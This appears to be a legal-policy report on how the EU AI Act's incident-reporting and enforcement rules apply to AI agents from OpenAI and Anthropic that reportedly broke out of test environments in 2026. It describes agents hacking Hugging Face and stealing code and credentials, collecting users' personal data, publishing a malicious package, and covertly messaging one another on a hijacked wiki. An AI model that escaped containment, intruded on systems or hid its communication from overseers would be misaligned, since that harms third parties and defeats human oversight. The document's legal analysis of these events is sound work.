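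Virkkunen did not name Meta when she disclosed the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that she also mentioned several Chinese companies. Neither it nor Stanciuc, writing in December about possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, explains Meta's absence. The Commission had earlier confirmed, without naming the recipients, that it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, so Meta may have received one too.

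## What the companies had to report to Brussels, and what they did report

According to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their models' break-ins before they told the public. The AI Act may have required them to tell the Commission, depending on whether a break-in at another company is a "serious incident", the Act's term for events that providers must report.

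### The duty and the definition

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of models with systemic risk to record what they learn about serious incidents and about ways to correct them, and to report it "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't define "undue delay" as a number of days.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

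- a person's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption in the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "directly or indirectly" allow for a loose causal link, but the harm must actually occur. An agent that escapes its test environment but causes no harm does not meet the definition. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have widely criticised.

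The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 is about models. The difference probably matters little here, because a model that runs with tools and acts on other computers is a system in any ordinary sense.

### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) gives signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, fixed deadlines instead of "without undue delay".

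| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

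The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, regardless of when the attack took place. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report.

A company that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time, because it learns of incidents later. The code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report problems.

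The initial report has to cover seven points, as far as the company knows them: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, can follow later, as can any related pattern the company has noticed while monitoring a model on the market.

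Until an incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The company must send a final report within 60 days of that point and keep its records for at least five years.

The code has no separate deadline for near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument for not reporting the message board that its staff noticed in May and June, as long as it knew of no harm outside the company. Once it knew about Hugging Face, the message board belonged in its report as part of the chain of events.

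### The Commission's template

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the form's fields follow Commitment 9, and providers can use the form to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c).

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains how the form works. A provider that lacks some of the information has to record that it is missing, and can still file the report. The Commission states that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal, a group of law firms, compares this to the notices that companies must send after a data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which do not automatically lead to penalties. It also criticises the form for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate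 or final.

The rule on wrongdoing gives companies a reason to report doubtful cases, because they can notify the AI Office and still argue later that the Act did not apply.

### Whether a break-in counts

The code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not list such breaches among the four harms. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail for any term the Act defines, including "serious incident".

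A company could therefore argue that it has to report a break-in only if the break-in also caused one of the four harms. The five-day deadline would still have a purpose on this reading. For example, if a cyberattack seriously harmed property, the company would have five days to report it instead of 15.

The opposing argument is that the code explicitly names cyberattacks, and that the Commission has confirmed the code as an adequate way to comply. The narrow reading fits the wording of the Act better, but a signatory that relies on the code to prove compliance would take a risk by ignoring one of the code's categories.

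In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidelines that include criteria for serious harm to property. The guidelines concern Article 73, a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, but the term "serious incident" has the same definition there. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the criteria include the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage.

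The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured nobody, as far as is known. It also does not look like an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days and found no tampering with its public models and datasets. That leaves two possible harms:

- **Property.** The agents copied private source code and collected credentials. Hugging Face can replace credentials, but it cannot make the copied code secret again. The Act does not settle whether a loss of secrecy is harm to property.
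- **Fundamental rights.** EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right, so the theft of such data could qualify. The only customer records that the agents are known to have read were technical data about searches, which makes this argument fairly weak unless more comes to light.

Some of Anthropic's cases fit the definition better, although they were much smaller. Claude Opus 4.7 collected users' email addresses and chat histories. This is the clearest candidate for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, but only if EU data protection law covers the unnamed company or its users. The same condition applies to the personal information that the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read.

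It is harder to judge whether the break-ins by Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's internal research model caused serious harm to property, because it is unclear what data the models reached or what the intrusions cost. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published may partly have been a near miss. Anthropic believes only security companies ran it, but ordinary users could have installed it too.

Outside experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that it probably was not, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from such tests, either in the code or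 in guidance on Article 55. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released in Europe, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it.

The code weakens OpenAI's possible reply that Sol was running without its usual filters. For the purpose of managing systemic risk, it treats the most advanced versions of a model as the same model even if they have few or no safeguards. It also applies the reporting commitment to the model's entire lifecycle.

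### What the companies told the Commission

On 31 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published its first three cases, Commission officials spoke to reporters in Brussels. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official who said both companies had privately told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The companies were going to send more information, and the Commission would then see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". Another official said the incidents showed how important it was for developers to monitor their models.

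The officials did not describe these contacts as reports under Article 55. A company can brief the Commission by telephone without covering the seven points that the code requires in an initial report.

The evidence of a formal notice from OpenAI is better. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from 26 August, links to an earlier Euractiv article reporting that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch also write that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. OpenAI thus chose to notify the office even though it could have invoked the research exemption for the prototype that carried out most of the attack. It is unclear whether Anthropic also filed a formal report.

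OpenAI had published little about how it would handle such reports. In a November 2025 assessment of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI. By summer 2026 OpenAI had a Frontier Governance Framework. According to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), the framework explains how the company's practices, including incident response, align with the code. OpenAI published that article on 31 July, ten days after admitting the attack on Hugging Face, but did not mention the attack in it.

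### The known dates beside the deadlines

The table below assumes that each case was a serious incident and that the company had to report it. It counts the days from when the company is known to have connected the case to its own models.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: first three cases | Anthropic: fourth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | From April 2026 | January 2026 |
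| Company became aware | 20 July | 23–24 July | August, day unknown |
| Five-day deadline (cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 29 July, counting from 24 July | Unknown |
| 15-day deadline (property or fundamental rights) | 4 August | 8 August, counting from 24 July | Unknown |
| Commission informed | Before the announcement of 21 July, according to officials | Before the publication of 30 July, according to officials | Unknown |
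| Formal report | Filed, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 9 September |

If the officials were right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of finding Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files. That would have met even the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure, if the message contained what an initial report requires.

Anthropic's timing is less certain. It had found its first three cases by 24 July, so a briefing by 29 July would have met the five-day deadline, but one on 30 July, just before publication, would have been a day late. The officials' statement is compatible with either date. It cannot cover the fourth case, which Anthropic discovered only in August.

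The updates due every four weeks matter because both companies' first public accounts contained mistakes. If OpenAI filed its initial report between 20 and 25 July and the incident was still unresolved, its first update was due between 17 and 22 August. By then it had publicly corrected its description of the prototype as a "pre-release" model. If Anthropic filed on 29 July, its second update was due by 23 September, two weeks after it withdrew part of its explanation for the first three cases. Neither company has made its reports public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission received these corrections.

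### Criticism of OpenAI's later reports

OpenAI's reporting drew more criticism in September, when two earlier incidents came to light. In the spring, its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and used it to message one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the agents wrote about 18,000 posts over two months and that outside researchers discovered them. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

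Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Regnier would not say when it arrived. He told reporters that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take.

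The code's reporting deadlines probably did not apply, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines do not cover this kind of event. If they did apply, and OpenAI sent the report only when it confirmed the case publicly, it would have missed the five-day deadline and perhaps the 15-day one.

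OpenAI called the wiki case misalignment, meaning that its models had acted in ways it did not intend. It said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised its own disclosure framework. The point about standards is fair for harmless cases, for which the Act sets no clear rule, but it does not explain why OpenAI's leaders waited weeks to make the case public.

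The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, presents this as a failure to report the incident as EU rules require.

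That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Euractiv concedes the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the agents caused none of the four harms, and it had nothing to report under Article 55. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt would probably be only a near miss.

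Euractiv also writes that OpenAI did not report the wiki case, which contradicts Regnier. His statement is the stronger evidence, because he spoke on the record for the authority that receives the reports. OpenAI therefore appears to have reported the case, even though it is hard to identify any harm that required a report. This weakens Euractiv's suggestion that OpenAI interprets its duty narrowly, reporting only its most serious incidents.

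On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced its promised framework, which is meant to speed up its incident reporting. The Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

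## The enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission in July 2026 about their models' break-ins, the Commission could not force either company to answer questions. Since 2 August, Articles 90 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act have allowed it to demand documents, test a model itself, have a model taken off the EU market and fine its provider. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, but the models in the summer's incidents are newer.

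The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. An implementing regulation is a set of binding rules that the Commission adopts to carry out an existing law. The Commission adopted this one on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so the Commission had its enforcement powers for eight days before the procedural rules took effect.

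### Talks before any formal step

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The office has held these informal talks with providers since 2025 and planned to continue or intensify them after August 2026. It may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

The Act also lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or a corrective measure. The dialogue is optional, so a company cannot object that the office skipped it. The Act sets a subject only for the dialogue before a request for access: the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other measures to reduce such risk. That would cover the test environments and monitoring that failed in the summer.

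Refusing a dialogue is not among the conduct that the Commission can fine under Article 101. The office therefore has a reason to move on to a request for information if a company is evasive.

### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. In OpenAI's case, this could include records of the agents' runs and of how staff handled the monitoring alert in June.

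A request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- what information the Commission requires;
- the period for answering;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The provider or its EU representative must then supply the information. Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum period for answering. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission must consider the circumstances when it sets a deadline. It can grant an extension if the company gives reasons before the deadline.

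In some other fields, EU law distinguishes a simple request for information from a request by decision. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for example, the Commission can fine a company for answering a simple request falsely, but not for leaving it unanswered. If the Commission adopts a formal decision requiring the information, it can also fine the company for not answering.

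The AI Act has only one kind of information request. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had to answer the requests they received in 2026, even though the Commission had not opened a case. The procedural regulation does use the word "decision" for requests for access to a model, which come later in the process.

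Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described two ways of using Article 91. The office could send requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice as routine supervision, which would reveal gaps early, or it could wait for a specific failure before sending any, which would suggest that it meant to be reactive. He also noted that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed the code can expect more requests and must give more detail.

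### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It can also include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

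An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's procedural rules. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.

After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers to assess the matter once it has informed the AI Board, but it does not have to. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces the Act's explanatory passage, under which alerts should trigger follow-ups "such as investigations". The Commission can also send a request for information without an alert, and the panel can ask it to send one if the panel needs the information for its own work.

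Article 90 requires only a suspected risk, unlike the definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm. The panel could therefore issue an alert about the summer's incidents without proving that anyone in the EU was harmed. An agent's break-in to American servers could be enough if the panel had reason to think that the same model might break into servers in Europe.

### Testing the model itself

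Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to evaluate a model for either of two purposes. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground covers only models with systemic risk, but it does not require the Commission to have requested information first.

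For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or by other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's procedural regulation goes into much more detail. Access can extend to:

- the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour;
- the computers that host the model;
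- the system's internal state while someone is using the model, including the ability to change it.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their hacking tests without the filters that customers encounter, so the Commission would need more than an ordinary customer account to repeat them.

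The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's use of the model. From those logs, a provider might learn what the evaluators were testing and adjust the model to do well.

These rules could have helped the EU earlier in 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. Article 92 does not require providers to wait for an evaluation before they release a model, although The Next Web describes the new power as a right to demand evaluations before a model's release in the EU.

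The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, recruit others through a public call or use the EU's general procedure for hiring experts. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with providers, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months.

That could be a problem for some of the organisations that know these incidents best. METR has had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Irregular builds test environments for several developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude such organisations, but OpenAI or Anthropic could object to them because of these contracts. Christoph writes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The European Commission announced in August that the AI Office had strengthened its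 own expertise by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser.

An evaluation would show more about what the models can do than about what happened in July. The evidence of the attack is in the companies' records, which the Commission can request under Article 91. OpenAI has also stopped using the prototype that carried out most of the attack. The Commission could test it only if OpenAI kept a copy and the Act covers the prototype.

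### Corrective measures and binding commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider where necessary and appropriate. These requests are close to orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. They can require a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers and the duty to appoint an EU representative;
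- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties most relevant to the summer's incidents. To get OpenAI to isolate its tests better, the Commission would apparently first have to evaluate a model and find a serious concern. It could still fine OpenAI for breaching Article 55, since Article 101 covers every relevant provision of the Act, but a fine would not itself specify how the company must run its tests.

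Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the most severe measures, yet Article 93 sets no special condition for using them. In EU product law, withdrawal generally stops further supply, and recall also takes back what customers already have. Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic use models that run on computers the companies own or rent, so either measure would probably mean switching off access in the EU.

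The provider of a model with systemic risk can try to avoid such measures by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the law by promising to change its behaviour.

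OpenAI and Anthropic could offer the changes they have already announced, such as stricter isolation and monitoring of their tests, as binding commitments. The companies can currently drop these policies whenever they like, but a binding commitment would prevent that, at least while the Commission's decision remained in force.

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

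A provider might challenge the legal basis for such an order. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the articles the regulation is based on authorise the Commission to set out detailed arrangements and safeguards. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only explains how to do so quickly.

### What formal proceedings add

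The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine against a named company. Article 5 of the procedural regulation defines them as proceedings "in view of the possible adoption of decisions" under Article 101. At that stage, the Commission has not yet decided that the company broke the law. It can use all the powers described so far without opening proceedings, so a request for information does not by itself show that it is considering a fine.

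The regulation sets no threshold of suspicion for opening proceedings and no deadline for finishing them, and it does not require the Commission to announce them. Its introductory text refers to "investigations" that the Commission may carry out before opening proceedings, so the word "investigation" does not by itself mean that proceedings have been opened.

The events that can lead to proceedings include a complaint from a downstream provider, meaning a company that builds its own AI system on someone else's model. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. It can reopen them later for reasons that include:

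- the company has broken its binding commitments;
- the measures that the Commission requested have not worked;
- the decision to close the case relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

A company that got a case closed by giving a misleading account of an incident could therefore face the same case again.

### How a provider can defend itself

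Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives after the deadline. The reply can be at most 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets redacted. The provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents if they agree not to share the contents with anyone who has not signed the same terms. Neither the provider nor its outside experts can see the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel.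 If Hugging Face gave the Commission confidential details about its security, OpenAI's outside experts might be able to read them, but OpenAI's own staff could not.

Article 94 applies further safeguards from the EU's general law on product surveillance. Under that law, an authority must give reasons for a measure and must normally hear the company before imposing it. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the article under the title "Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model".

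The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so besides deciding whether the Commission acted lawfully, it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This makes an appeal somewhat risky for the provider.

### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing or repeated, the period begins when it stops. A request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart the five years. The total cannot normally exceed ten years, though time while a Commission decision is before the court does not count.

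If the relevant conduct was OpenAI's failure to contain its agents, and it ended when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July 2026, the Commission would initially have until July 2031 to impose a fine. A request sent in October 2026 would extend this deadline to October 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036. Whether the Commission can fine conduct from before its powers began on 2 August 2026 is a separate legal question.

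### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101* limits a fine to 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover (its revenue) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover in euros, the maximum is:

maximum fine = the greater of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. The fixed amount matters only for companies with a lower turnover. A provider with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover.

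OpenAI and Anthropic both had revenue far above €500 million in 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, based on audited financial documents that Zitron saw and says the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, based on a prospectus that Reuters reviewed.

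These figures would apply to a fine in 2026, if "preceding financial year" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law. But a fine before 2027 is very unlikely, because the Commission had not opened a case by 6 December and must give a company at least 21 days to answer its findings. For a fine in 2027, 2026 revenue would count.

Both companies grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and about $17 billion in the third quarter (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn*).

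OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That implies about $6.7 billion in the second quarter. The table converts dollars at €0.90, roughly the rate Kitson uses.

| Company and period | Revenue | 3% in dollars | 3% in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $392 million | €353 million |
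| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | About $138 million | About €124 million |
| OpenAI, April to September 2026 | About $16.7 billion | About $500 million | About €450 million |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | About $33.3 billion | About $1 billion | About €900 million |

The 2026 figures cover only part of the year, so the maximum fine in 2027 would be higher. Anthropic's maximum would be at least seven times the one based on its 2025 revenue, and probably larger than OpenAI's. Kitson warns that the companies' revenues are hard to compare because they use different accounting methods.

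A fine could be much smaller than the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account any binding commitments and any commitments under a code of practice, such as the one both companies signed. Article 101 does not specify how much these commitments should count, or whether breaking one should increase the fine.

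The Commission may also have to weigh the political consequences of enforcement. According to The Next Web, US President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

### Fines for misleading answers

Article 101 lists four separate grounds for a fine. A provider can be liable if it:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
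- fails to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

If OpenAI gave a misleading answer about the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission could fine it for that answer without proving that the attack itself involved a breach of the Act. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that giving a misleading answer, refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

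Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds. Christoph incorrectly gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that fail to comply with information requests or deny access to a model. Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine for a misleading answer would be $392 million, compared with about $131 million at Christoph's rate.

Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent, so a company can be liable without lying. OpenAI and Anthropic have both already had to correct public statements about the incidents. Those statements were not answers to an Article 91 request, but the same mistakes in such an answer could lead to a fine if the company had not checked its facts properly. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to prepare for requests with legal review and accuracy checks.

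### The same steps under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act against very large online platforms since 2023, in a similar sequence of information requests, formal proceedings, preliminary findings and possible fines. Platforms can also offer commitments to end a case. But that law gives the Commission stronger means in several respects:

| | AI Act, for model providers | Digital Services Act, for very large platforms |
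|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | The same as for breaking the main rules | 1% of turnover |
| Inspections at the company's offices | Not among the powers in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes |
| Daily penalties for delay | Mentioned in Article 101, but without a rate | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

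The lack of an inspection power could matter if the Commission doubts a company's answers. METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises because OpenAI let them in. The Commission could request the same records under Article 91, but it would have to rely on OpenAI to find and hand them over. Its main protection against an incomplete answer is the threat of a fine.

The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously.

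The Commission has also used that law in a case involving generative AI. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over its Grok tool after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

Christoph doubts that the AI Office can work as fast as the team for the Digital Services Act, which had more staff and years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk is small. He cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

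## The first information requests, August and September 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they began, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for such providers, so he is well placed to know what they received.

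The heading recalls the Digital Services Act, which separates simple requests from binding ones. The AI Act makes no such distinction, but Euractiv describes a similar two-step practice in which the Commission can send a second request if a company does not reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission may therefore have chosen a gentler first step than the Act requires.

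### Dates, numbers and recipients

Press reports give different dates for the letters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, confirmed them in a Euractiv interview published on 26 August, saying that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, covers a Commission statement of 1 September, so readers could think the requests were new that day. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives both 24 August and "the end of August". The most reliable date is 24 August, since Mätzler also gives it and it fits Virkkunen's interview.

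The number of recipients is less clear. Euractiv writes that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but gives no number for the safety questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman gave the same figure for the requests as a whole and said the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission repeated the overall figure on 1 September, so "more than 30" is probably the total.

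Both versions could be right if most companies that received safety questions also received copyright questions. Mätzler's account suggests they did, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" about their duties under Article 55. The Commission has not said how many companies received the additional questions.

The Commission did not name any recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. According to Kurs' *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, which draws on the Italian news agency ANSA, the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but did not say whether they were among the 30. Wright writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "reportedly" received requests, but does not say who reported it.

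In her interview, Virkkunen said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic could be in either group, since both had been in contact with the Commission about their incidents since July. Virkkunen named them publicly only in October, as Euronews reported.

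### Questions about safety and security

Virkkunen told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know from developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect their models and the physical infrastructure, above all against people or AI stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

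The question about theft corresponds to the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. That duty fits the summer's incidents poorly, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that anyone had stolen a model. Virkkunen's mention of theft by AI relates to loss of control, since an escaped model could in principle copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. But a company could answer the question fully without explaining how its agents had reached the internet.

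Monitoring after release is also not very relevant, since the break-ins happened during tests. The question about outside evaluators is more relevant, because Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments that an outside company, Irregular, had built.

The questions Wright describes fit the incidents much better. He says the AI Office asked how companies test models for cybersecurity risks, which safeguards prevent unauthorised actions, and what staff do when a model escapes. His account is second-hand, however, while Virkkunen is responsible for the office that sent the letters. She may have mentioned only some of the questions, so the accounts do not necessarily conflict.

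Most press reports linked the requests to the break-ins, partly because of the timing. When reporters asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier about the incidents on 1 September, he said the Commission took such events very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but gave no details of those discussions. The letters may have been a response to the incidents, or the office may have planned to start with a general round of questions as soon as it had the power.

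### Questions about copyright and training data

The copyright questions concern the copyright policy and the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires every provider to have. The Commission has issued a form for the summary. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the completed form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers disclosed little about their training data and some disclosed nothing.

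This problem predated the break-ins. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an official who complained in March that large providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. The office would therefore have had good reason to send the copyright questions even if no agent had left its test environment.

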